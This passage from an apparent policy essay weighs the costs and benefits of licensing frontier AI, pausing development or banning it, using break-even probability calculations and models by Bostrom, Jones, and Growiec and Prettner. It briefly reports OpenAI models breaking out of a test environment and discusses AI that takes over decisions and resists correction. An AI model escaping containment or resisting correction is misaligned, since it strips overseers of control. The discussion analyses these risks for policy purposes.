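Anthropic's June 2026 proposal (Anthropic 2026) doesn't require prior approval either. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would regularly check their work. For specific violations, an agency could fine a developer or stop it from releasing further models until it fixed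 the problem. Violations would include things such as a missing report or a finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

Amodei, the company's chief executive, makes the plan sound more like a licence in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares it to the regulation of aircraft and says the government should block or reverse the release of models that don't meet high safety standards. An airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, so rules that closely copied aviation law would require permission before release.

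OpenAI's plan from the same month is weaker. A government centre would have to test each frontier model before release but couldn't block it, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering a power to block unsafe models in September, which companies could challenge in federal court. They hadn't settled how much power the government would have.

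The closest thing to a licence in the United States arose without a new law. *Free to Build* reports that a June 2026 executive order asked developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. The order said it didn't authorise mandatory licensing. Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department used export controls to remove Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from public access. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its June 26 launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad launch by July 8. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the early-access programme is voluntary in name only.

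### Fees, tests and three larger costs

The direct cost of licensing is small. The Romney bill authorised $50 million for its office. If a licensing office cost that much every year, and developers spent $10 million testing each of 15 new models a year, the direct cost over ten years would be $2 billion. Licensing also has three indirect costs. The figures for them below are invented to show how to do the calculation.

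While a finished model waits for approval, users go without its improvements. Suppose a year of progress makes frontier models worth $200 billion a year more to users. If every release comes 90 days late, users are always about three months behind and lose roughly $50 billion a year, or $500 billion over ten years. A 12-day delay for every release, matching the time between GPT-5.6's limited launch and its clearance, would cost $66 billion over the same ten years.

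Requiring a licence to train a model can cost much more than requiring one to release it, because delaying one model may delay the next. If each generation takes 15 months instead of 12, progress runs at four-fifths of its former speed and falls further behind every year. The loss over ten years is then $2 trillion.

Licensing creates a barrier to entry because a new company pays about as much for a licence as a large, established one. A $10 million test takes 0.02% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in sales, but 10% of the revenue of a company with $100 million. Investors may also refuse to fund a model that might never get a licence. Society loses the benefits that the deterred companies would have offered users beyond what existing companies provide. If licensing deters five developers over the decade, and each would have provided $10 billion of extra benefits a year for five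 years, the loss is $250 billion.

Licensing entrenches the companies that already have licences. With fewer challengers, they can charge more and improve their products more slowly. If customers spend $500 billion a year and prices rise by 5 percent, customers pay up to $25 billion more, but that money goes to shareholders. Society loses only the value of the use that customers give up, which is about $1 billion a year if usage falls by a tenth. The loss from slower improvement is larger. If the yearly $200 billion gain shrinks by 2 percent, users lose $200 billion over ten years, which brings the cost of entrenchment to about $210 billion.

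### Evidence from drugs, reactors and apps

In 1962, American drug law changed from something like a veto to a licence. Until then, a company could sell a new drug if the regulator didn't object within a set time. Congress then required the regulator's approval and proof that the drug worked. In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the change, based on the earlier relationship between new drugs and the size of the market. Companies actually introduced fewer than half that number. He concluded that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones.

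Critics replied that new drug introductions had begun to fall before 1962, and that they also fell in Britain, which had no equivalent law. Henry Grabowski and colleagues compared the two countries in 1978 and still attributed part of the American decline to regulation. Peltzman's figure therefore probably overstates the law's effect, but the law still had some effect.

Nuclear power shows how expensive and slow a license application can be. The American reactor company NuScale says it spent more than $500 million preparing to have its first design certified, and the regulator's technical review took over three years. Some of that money must have paid for engineering the company needed anyway. Still, even a tenth of that amount would be more than five times the $10 million in the AI example, and a three-year wait would outlast several generations of models.

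Rules can deter newcomers even when nobody needs permission. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019 and found that the EU's data-protection law, which took effect in 2018, drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the entry of new ones. But app developers often can't afford a lawyer, while anyone who can train a frontier model has a great deal of money. For AI, the delay in getting a license and the risk of being refused one would probably deter more newcomers than the paperwork.

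### The required probability with indirect costs

Suppose requiring a licence to release models would remove 2 percent of the baseline risk. With the loss from a catastrophe still at $2,000 trillion, that reduction is worth $40 trillion if a catastrophe would otherwise occur. The delay, entry and entrenchment costs are forgone benefits, so the full break-even formula applies.

| Costs counted | Total over ten years | Required probability |
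|---|---|---|
| Office and tests | $2 billion | 0.005% |
| Adding a 90-day delay | $502 billion | 1.2% |
| Adding deterred newcomers | $752 billion | 1.8% |
| Adding entrenchment | $962 billion | 2.3% |
| All of these, with a licence to train | $2.46 trillion | 5.8% |

The indirect costs raise the required probability from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 43, or 2.3 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent would support the licence if they counted only its budget, but oppose it if they also counted the indirect costs. Delay is the largest cost and probably the easiest to reduce. Cutting the delay to 12 days lowers the required probability to 1.3 percent.

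If the release licence removed 10 percent of the risk instead of 2 percent, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it would be 0.5 percent. If it removed only 0.5 percent of the risk, the probability would have to be 8.8 percent.

The last row assumes that a licence to train is no more effective than a licence to release, which probably understates its effectiveness. Both Senate bills define deployment as giving people outside the company access to a model, so under a release licence a developer could keep using a dangerous model internally. The OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 were unreleased, so a release licence wouldn't have stopped them. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups cited such incidents and called for more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally". A licence to train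 would have to remove about 5 percent of the risk, instead of 2 percent, to be justified at the same probability of catastrophe as a release licence.

### Whether thresholds spare small companies

A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time because training runs keep growing, which weakens the reply supporters often give that licensing would apply only to very large models or very rich companies. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that month that there would be between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. At the 10²⁶ threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, it forecast growth from 2 models to between 45 and 148.

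To get these figures, they projected that the compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year and assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go to training models for release. They divided that share between large and small models following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

The forecast counts models rather than companies, and a few big developers could account for many of them. It also includes models that nobody offers in Europe or the United States. However, it leaves out companies that might need a licence for their modified version of someone else's model. It is therefore good evidence that a fixed threshold would soon cover many models well behind the frontier, but poor evidence that a hundred start-ups would need licences.

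That would matter mainly because it would create queues. The median forecast implies an average of about 37 new models a year above the EU threshold, more than twice as many as in the cost example. Testing the extra 22 would cost $220 million a year, which is trivial compared with the cost of delay. But an office with enough staff for 15 reviews a year would fall further behind every year. Khan points out that OpenAI's proposed test matters only to the extent that the testing centre can keep up, because developers could release models it hadn't finished testing. Under a licensing system, the same staff shortage would delay the release of models.

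A moving threshold avoids this. Kumar and Manning expect that a steady 14 to 16 models a year would be within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. But if training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, as they have recently, a model trained on as much compute as today's largest would fall out of that range in about 18 months. It would be just as dangerous then, unless society had built defences against it by that time.

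Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds help small companies more, because they would exempt a start-up with a large model and little money. But nobody would have to check the start-up's model, which may be as dangerous as a rich company's.

No threshold can do much to prevent entrenchment, because the newcomers that put pressure on the leading companies are the ones that reach the frontier, and they would need a licence just as they began to compete. Khan describes the testing and audit requirements in OpenAI's plan as a "tollbooth" at that point, and says the effect depends on where the threshold sits and who pays. Who pays is fairly easy to change. In the cost example, the government could pay for all the tests for $150 million a year. The direct cost would stay the same, because someone has to pay for the tests anyway, but newcomers would have one less reason to stay out.

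### The arguments about whether licensing works

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2023 that licensing is neither feasible nor effective. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper over time, so a government that wants to keep that ability from dangerous people has to police more and more developers. Criminals also won't apply for licences. Kapoor and Narayanan think licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies, so a flaw in one model could affect many users. They prefer to strengthen defences against the harm people might do with AI.

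Their argument is strong when the danger is that terrorists will misuse an ability that thousands of groups can eventually afford. A licence then only buys time, and its efficacy depends on what defenders do with it. The argument is weaker when the danger is losing control of the most capable model in the world. Very few companies can train that model when it first becomes possible, and an official can check a few companies. (Some of the work might move to countries that don't require a licence.)

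Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the best-known early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*, also in 2023. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and that once a model is out, developers struggle to prevent misuse or stop the abilities from spreading. A check after release may therefore come too late. They proposed safety standards, reporting duties and ways to enforce compliance, with licensing as one option.

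Amodei thinks strict rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024. Nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a law might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real risks. He believes this has changed, partly because Mythos showed that models can threaten cybersecurity. If he is right, licensing is now more effective, which makes it easier to justify even for someone whose estimate of the baseline risk hasn't changed. But his best evidence concerns cyberattacks, and Khan notes that there is still no accepted way to measure loss of control.

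Officials could also abuse the power to refuse a licence. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election. It accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, a right to go to court and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to sue before it could block anything, with temporary restrictions allowed when a catastrophe is imminent. These protections make abuse less likely, but a court case gives a dangerous model more time in public use.

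### How much proof to demand

Under a licensing system, officials have to decide how safe a model must look before they approve it. Drug regulators face a similar question. By luck, a trial can make a useless drug look effective or an effective drug look useless. By convention, trials allow a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will look effective, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what chance would minimise the expected harm to patients.

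Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier version of the paper, set out the method.

1. Put a number on the harm of approving a useless drug. They used the average harm from the side effects of medical treatment, 0.07 per patient on a scale where 1 is death.
2. Do the same for rejecting a drug that works. This depends on the disease, and comes to 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.
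3. Add the harm done by the trial itself. A bigger trial makes fewer errors, but it gives more people a drug that may be useless and makes everyone else wait longer for one that may work.
4. Starting from an even chance that the drug works, find the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group and a 27.9 percent chance of approving a useless drug. The chance is that high because patients with such a deadly disease lose far more if the regulator rejects a drug that works than if it approves one that doesn't. For prostate cancer, the best trial has 2,414 patients in each group, and that chance is 1.2 percent. In the published version, Isakov and colleagues give ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. The usual limit of 2.5 percent is therefore much too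 strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer.

The full break-even formula gives a similar standard for AI models. If refusing a model would prevent any catastrophe it would cause, and the only cost is its lost benefits B, the official should refuse it whenever the probability of that catastrophe is above B / (L + B). The cut-off is 1 in 20,000 for a model worth $100 billion to users and 1 in 200 for one worth $10 trillion, so the official should accept a higher risk from a more useful model.

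Drug regulators can measure their error rates because thousands of people can take the same pill. AI regulators can't do the same by releasing a model thousands of times and counting the catastrophes. To approve the $100 billion model, an official would have to be 99.995 percent sure that it wouldn't cause a catastrophe, and no test of loss of control can provide that much confidence by itself. The decision would therefore depend mainly on how dangerous the official thought such models were before testing began. An official who initially put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million would approve almost every model, making the licence an expensive formality, while one who put it at 1 in 100 would refuse almost every model, making the licence effectively a ban.

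## Pauses and bans

A pause holds back all frontier development at once, whereas refusing a licence holds back one model. The cost of a pause depends mainly on how long it lasts. A short pause, perhaps to finish a particular piece of safety work, lasts from a few months to a year or two. A long delay lasts a decade or more. The AI Futures Project, for example, proposes putting off superintelligence until 2040. Development could also be banned indefinitely.

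Some bans are in effect very long delays. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that they still seem to want superintelligence to be built eventually. Unlike a permanent ban, which denies everyone the full benefits of AI, a delay denies them only to people who die before it ends.

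### What people give up by waiting

The largest benefit a pause would delay is probably medical. Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. About 62 million people die each year, and if he is right, those who die during a pause lose the years that these treatments would have given them.

Pauses and bans also reduce economic growth. If AI would raise growth from 2 percent a year to 10, a one-year delay leaves the economy about 7 percent smaller than it would have been, for as long as the fast growth lasts.

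The third loss is protection from other dangers, since advanced AI might help to stop an engineered pandemic or avert a war. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if AI accounts for a large share of it, and to increase it if AI's share is small. This loss is probably minor for a short pause. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of global catastrophe each year, and advanced AI would halve it. A one-year pause would then add 0.05 percentage points of risk, and a 20-year delay would add about one point.

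### One year's deaths

People in online debates about pausing have used a simple calculation that counts only deaths. About 0.7 percent of the world's people die each year. Even if AI would have prevented every death from the day it arrived, a one-year pause would cost the lives of at most 0.7 percent of people alive. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the pause therefore has to cut its probability by 0.7 percentage points to save as many people as it loses:

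required probability = 0.7% / efficacy

A pause that removes a tenth of the risk is justified if the probability of catastrophe is at least 7 percent. If it removes half, the threshold is 1.4 percent. (The full break-even formula gives 6.5 and 1.4 percent.) If the catastrophe killed 5 billion people instead of everyone, the thresholds would be about 11 and 2.3 percent.

The real cost of a year's pause would probably be lower, because new treatments take time to test and distribute. But the calculation leaves out growth and protection from other dangers, and the result depends on how much a pause reduces the risk. In one online exchange, a supporter of pausing guessed that a one-year pause right around when human-level AI arrives would raise the chance of survival by at least ten percentage points. Someone who put the total risk at not much more than 10 percent replied that hardly any policy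 could do that. By this calculation, though, a pause at a risk of 10 percent needs to remove only 7 percent of that risk, or 0.7 percentage points, to be justified.

Longer delays are harder to defend, because each added year leads to about as many deaths as the last and probably reduces the risk by less. The supporter also guessed that one year would provide about half the benefit of ten. If a ten-year delay removed 60 percent of the risk, and the first year alone removed 30 percent, the required probability would be 2.3 percent for the first year and 21 percent for the other nine. For the whole ten years it would be about 12 percent, so someone who puts the risk at 15 percent would prefer the ten-year delay to none but should stop after one year.

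### Bostrom's choice between now and never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If the launch goes well, everyone's yearly risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability of catastrophe x, launching raises life expectancy when

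(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97.1 percent. The full break-even formula gives the same threshold for a ban that removes all the risk. Under such a ban, each person loses 1,360 years if no catastrophe was coming and gains 40 years if one was, so the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the ban is 1,360 / (40 + 1,360).

The result depends on the enormous gain in lifespan. If AI raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the ban would be 33.3 percent. It would rise to 66.7 percent if life after AI were also twice as good.

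Doubting that AI could deliver such long lives lowers the risk needed to justify a ban by less than one might expect. Suppose a successful launch has only a 1 in 10 chance of leading to 1,400-year lives, and otherwise people get 60 years. The average is 194 years, and the risk of catastrophe must still be 79 percent to justify the ban. The small chance of a huge gain dominates the calculation because a person's thousandth year of life counts as much as their next year.

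### How long to wait

A government could also launch later, when safety research has made success more likely. In Bostrom's second model, each year of waiting removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk, but some people die before they can benefit. Waiting a little longer increases life expectancy as long as the current risk is above

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. The result is the probability of catastrophe needed to justify any pause. The table combines this probability with the best delays listed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

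| Share of risk removed per year | Required probability | Best delay at 20% risk | Best delay at 50% risk | Best delay at 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays make sense when the initial risk is high and research moves at a moderate speed. Waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and only a short delay is needed if research is fast enough to finish soon.

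These delays end long before AI is safe. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 19 percent, because after that the deaths during another year of waiting outweigh the reduction in risk.

The 19 percent figure is probably too high for a short pause. To get a life expectancy of 40 years from a constant death rate, Bostrom has to assume that 2.5 percent of people die every year. The true rate is about 0.7 percent, because most people now alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. He therefore overestimates deaths in the first year of a pause by a factor of more than three. Putting 0.7 percent into his formula lowers the required probability from 19 to 5.6 percent, close to the 7 percent from the simple calculation. The correction matters less for a delay of several decades, because many of today's middle-aged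 people would grow old in that time.

He also tests other assumptions for the case in which research removes 10 percent of the risk a year and the initial risk is 50 percent. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent a year lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. Adding the assumption that life after AI is twice as good shortens it to 6.7 years, and also assuming that people value extra years less the more they already have lengthens it to 8.4.

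### Pausing after AGI arrives

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have AGI (artificial general intelligence, which roughly matches people at most mental tasks), because they can study the real system and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, AGI is available immediately and safety then improves in stages.

1. For 3.6 months, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year.
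2. For the next year, it falls by 25 percent.
3. For five years after that, it falls by 5 percent a year, and then by 2 percent a year indefinitely.

The first two stages together remove 48 percent of the risk. If the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, the best plan is to pause for exactly those 1.3 years. At 5 percent, the best pause is 3.6 months, and at 80 percent it is 6.3 years.

Bostrom concludes that humanity should probably move quickly towards AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it widely. Speeding up development is sometimes the best plan. Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk is 20 percent, and safety improves by 5 percent a year until then. If developers could build AGI at once, the best plan in his model would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years, which would cut the risk to about 10 percent and bring the benefits 3.7 years sooner.

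But hurrying is dangerous if the pause might not happen. A developer that built AGI immediately and launched it without pausing would take a 20 percent risk, while five years of ordinary safety research would have reduced it to 15.5 percent. The argument for hurrying also depends on AGI bringing the expected burst of progress. In Gan's model, an early pause worked best unless stronger AI systems made safety research more productive.

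Far fewer people would die during a delay if people found a way to slow ageing without AGI. If everyone were confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to delay AGI for 50 years, since most people alive today could still expect to live to see it. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

### Ways a pause can backfire

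Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. Several would make the pause less effective. The rules might be mostly formalities, work might move to less careful countries, and an exemption for national security might push AI development into secret military programmes. He also mentions a compute overhang and the danger that a failed or premature campaign discredits later warnings.

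Other harms don't depend on how dangerous AI is. A pause could cause a recession, provoke conflict between countries that accuse each other of cheating, require an enforcement system that drifts towards totalitarianism, or become permanent.

Both kinds of harm can greatly raise the required probability. Suppose a one-year pause removes 10 percent of the risk if it goes well, but has a 1 in 4 chance of going badly and adding 10 percent. On average it then removes 5 percent of the risk, so the required probability doubles from 7 to 14 percent. If enforcing the pause also carries a 0.3 percent chance of a war that kills everyone, the cost rises from 0.7 to 1 percent of people alive, and the required probability reaches 20 percent.

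The size of these dangers depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead for extra safety work, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. However, he thinks the current lead is only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer but brings more risk of bureaucracy and militarisation. An international prohibition could also cover military projects but would need a much stronger enforcement system.

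A campaign can also do some good even if it fails. Politicians who reject a pause might fund more safety research as a compromise.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Bostrom measures the benefits of AI mainly in years of life, but *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*) starts with income. Its main comparison is between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it. Adoption raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a one-off risk of killing everyone. The highest risk worth taking is also the probability of catastrophe needed to justify a permanent ban that removes all of that risk.

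This probability depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at γ = 3 it adds a quarter as much.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited income immediately | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
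| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, satisfaction has a ceiling, so even unlimited income isn't worth much risk. With γ = 2, a year of life at today's average American income is worth 6 on Jones's scale, and no amount of money could make it worth more than 7. People who would otherwise stay at today's income forever should therefore accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction, or 14.3 percent, in exchange for unlimited wealth. But ordinary growth would eventually bring much of that wealth anyway. After discounting, that growth provides half of the gain, which lowers the cut-off to 7.1 percent.

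The benefit of living longer isn't subject to the same ceiling. If AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years and the cut-off at γ = 2 rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. Jones writes that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units".

His model also gives a way to include growth in the calculation for a one-year pause. At γ = 2, delaying the faster growth by a year is as bad as an extra 0.2 percentage points of extinction risk. The year's deaths bring the total to about 0.9 points, which is how much risk the pause has to remove to be justified. If it removes a tenth of the risk, the required probability rises from 7 percent to 9 percent. With γ close to 1, the delay in growth is as bad as about 0.7 points of risk, and the required probability is about 14 percent.

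Jones doesn't claim to know the size of the risk, but a simpler version of his model shows how much the best choice can depend on it. In it, society chooses how many years to run an AI that produces 10 percent annual growth. With γ = 1 and an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies income by 55 and carries a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the best choice is not to run it at all.

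### Growiec and Prettner's planner

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are more cautious. They consider a planner, acting for humanity, who must decide whether to develop AI that can do all human work. Such AI could raise growth toward the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. The planner may still prefer not to develop it if nobody can reduce the extinction risk to zero. They find this result could change only if satisfaction can rise without limit, as it does in Jones's model when γ is 1.

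They also reject the assumption that all of the danger arrives at launch. AI might take over with the right goals and cause a catastrophe later, because circumstances change and it resists correction. They calculate the probability of doom as

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all human work arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over decision-making, p₃ the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ the chance that it can't be corrected if its goals started out good. If all four are 50 percent, the probability of doom is 19 percent, and a third of that comes from AI that started with good goals.

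The risk of failure long after launch can strengthen the case for a ban more than the case for a short pause. Suppose AI launches safely but then carries a 0.1 percent risk of causing extinction each year. Over 50 years that adds up to 4.9 percent, which is enough to justify a permanent ban in Jones's growth-only case with γ = 2. A one-year pause might barely reduce this risk, because researchers may not discover the problem until the AI has been running for decades.

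### Why the models disagree

All the figures in this table are required probabilities for a permanent ban that would eliminate the risk.

| Model | What successful AI brings | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97% |
| Bostrom, discounting at 3% a year | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 44% |
| Bostrom | 60 years of life instead of 40 | 33% |
| Jones, γ = 2 | 10% growth and half the death rate | 29% |
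| Jones, γ = 2 | 10% growth | 4.9% |
| Jones, γ = 3 | 10% growth | 1.9% |

Longevity explains most of the gap. Someone who thinks AI will mainly make people richer should support a ban at a far lower risk of catastrophe than someone who expects it to stop ageing. Growiec and Prettner's planner values consumption and the survival of humanity but not longer individual lives, which helps explain the caution.

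The next most important assumption is the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra benefits lose their value. Jones applies strong curvature to income, as economists have long done. Bostrom applies much weaker curvature to years of life, based on studies of how people value their health. These choices are consistent, since a person could be indifferent to owning a tenth car and still want to live past 90.

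Discounting reduces the value of centuries of extra life much more than the value of the next 40 years, so a 3 percent discount rate cuts the probability of catastrophe needed to justify Bostrom's ban by more than half.

The results also depend on whose lives count. Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, and even they have conflicting interests. Suppose a one-year pause would remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe. For their own sake, someone with a 5 percent chance of dying that year should want the pause only if the risk is above 50 percent, while a healthy 20-year-old should want it if the risk is above 0.7 percent. Bostrom argues that giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor would favour an earlier launch.

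A delay looks much better if future generations count. Someone due to be born in 2150 loses very little if superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, but will never be born if humanity dies out. On this view, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the extinction risk from AI by more than the extinction risk other dangers add in that time. If those dangers would add 0.02 percentage points, the required probability for a pause that removes a tenth of the AI risk is only 0.2 percent, instead of 7 percent. Bostrom acknowledges that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be best from this perspective.

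Caring more about the future can raise or lower the cut-off, the probability of catastrophe above which a permanent ban is justified. In Jones's case of unlimited income with γ = 2, discounting the future less lowers the cut-off from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't affect mortality, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate. Jones adds up the welfare of everyone alive, so a permanent ban would deny every later generation the benefit of longer lives and also mean that fewer people are alive at any time.

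### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's analysis ignores future generations, even though Bostrom has argued for years that they matter enormously. Bostrom writes that his analysis covers only one perspective and doesn't by itself support any policy. Häggström anticipates this defence but rejects it, because Bostrom published this half of the analysis first, at a time when it might encourage companies to race ahead. A better defence is that governments rarely give much weight to people who might be born centuries from now, and often give little to foreigners alive today. That makes Bostrom's calculation relevant to politics, though it doesn't show that governments are right.

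Häggström also objects that the calculation replaces what people want with what would supposedly be good for them. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom's adjustment for the declining value of extra years addresses only part of this objection, because someone might refuse the gamble for reasons unrelated to lifespan, such as wanting humanity to continue.

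Häggström's third objection is about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a complete prohibition, but he wants the support of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Consent is also a problem for a ban, since people with fatal illnesses might not agree to give up their best chance of a cure. But their disease already exists, whereas launching superintelligence imposes a new danger on people who may have refused it.

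A commenter found a more uncomfortable implication in a footnote where Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. His first model therefore treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because in the second the surviving 3 percent could rebuild.

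One reply is that the model only shows when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. This doesn't fully answer the commenter, who points out that the later models also accept very high risks. In the second model, if the initial risk is 50 percent and research removes 5 percent of it a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32 percent. Another reply is that deliberately killing people differs morally from letting a risky technology go ahead, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. This is reasonable, but it means that life expectancy can't settle the question alone.

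### The November 2026 lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, and the nonprofits cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

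Those warnings could support a short halt much more easily than a permanent one. If Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent refers to the death of everyone, it would justify a one-year halt that removed a tenth of the risk, even counting the lost growth at γ = 2. It would justify a permanent halt only if AI's main benefit were higher income, since a ban that prevented large gains in lifespan would require a risk of at least 26.5 percent in Jones's model and far more in Bostrom's. An order against five American companies might remove much less than a tenth of the risk, because their foreign rivals could continue.

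## Adjusting for who complies

Most restrictions on AI, like the court order that Public Citizen wants, would leave some developers free to carry on. Coverage is the share of frontier AI development that a restriction actually binds. Displacement is the risk it adds because work moves to developers or countries it doesn't bind. Together they give

net efficacy = coverage × efficacy where the rule binds − displacement

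Displacement is measured against the baseline risk, so 10 points of displacement means added risk equal to a tenth of the baseline.

Suppose a rule would remove 30 percent of the risk if every developer obeyed it. If it binds only 60 percent of frontier development, it removes 18 percent, and if displacement then adds back 10 points, the net reduction is 8 percent. At the same cost, the required probability is 30/8, or 3.75, times what it would be under full compliance. For a rule that costs $6 trillion, with the loss from a catastrophe still at $2,000 trillion, the required probability rises from 1 percent to 3.75 percent. The multiple climbs faster as displacement grows, reaching 10 at 15 points and 30 at 17 points. Above 18 points, the rule adds more risk than it removes, and no probability of catastrophe justifies it.

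The cost may be lower, though, because developers outside the rule give up nothing. A rule with 60 percent coverage might cost only $3.6 trillion, and the required probability would then be 2.25 percent.

Multiplying by coverage also assumes that the risks from different developers add up, which is wrong when they are large. If two developers each have an independent 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is 75 percent. Making one of them safe leaves 50 percent, so covering half of development removes only a third of the risk. If each developer's chance were 1 percent, the same coverage would remove almost exactly half. People who think AI is very dangerous, who are usually the keenest on restrictions, should therefore be the most sceptical of partial ones.

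### How a restriction adds risk

The most obvious way displacement can happen is that work moves. A company might train its next model in a country without the rule, or its researchers might leave for a competitor. Such a move lowers the rule's coverage, but it counts as displacement only if the work becomes more dangerous because the new developer is less careful than the old one.

Rivals can also catch up without anyone moving. When the leading developer slows down, the others get closer, and a developer with a competitor just behind it has less time for safety tests.

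Finally, a cautious leader can lose its lead to a careless rival. Suppose a careful company has a 70 percent chance of building superintelligence first, and a careless one has a 30 percent chance. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if the careful company wins and 30 percent if the careless one does, so the overall risk is 16 percent. A rule that binds only the careful company halves its risk to 5 percent but cuts its chance of winning to 40 percent. The overall risk rises to 20 percent, even though the careful company is safer, because the careless one now has a 60 percent chance of winning.

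### What a lead is worth

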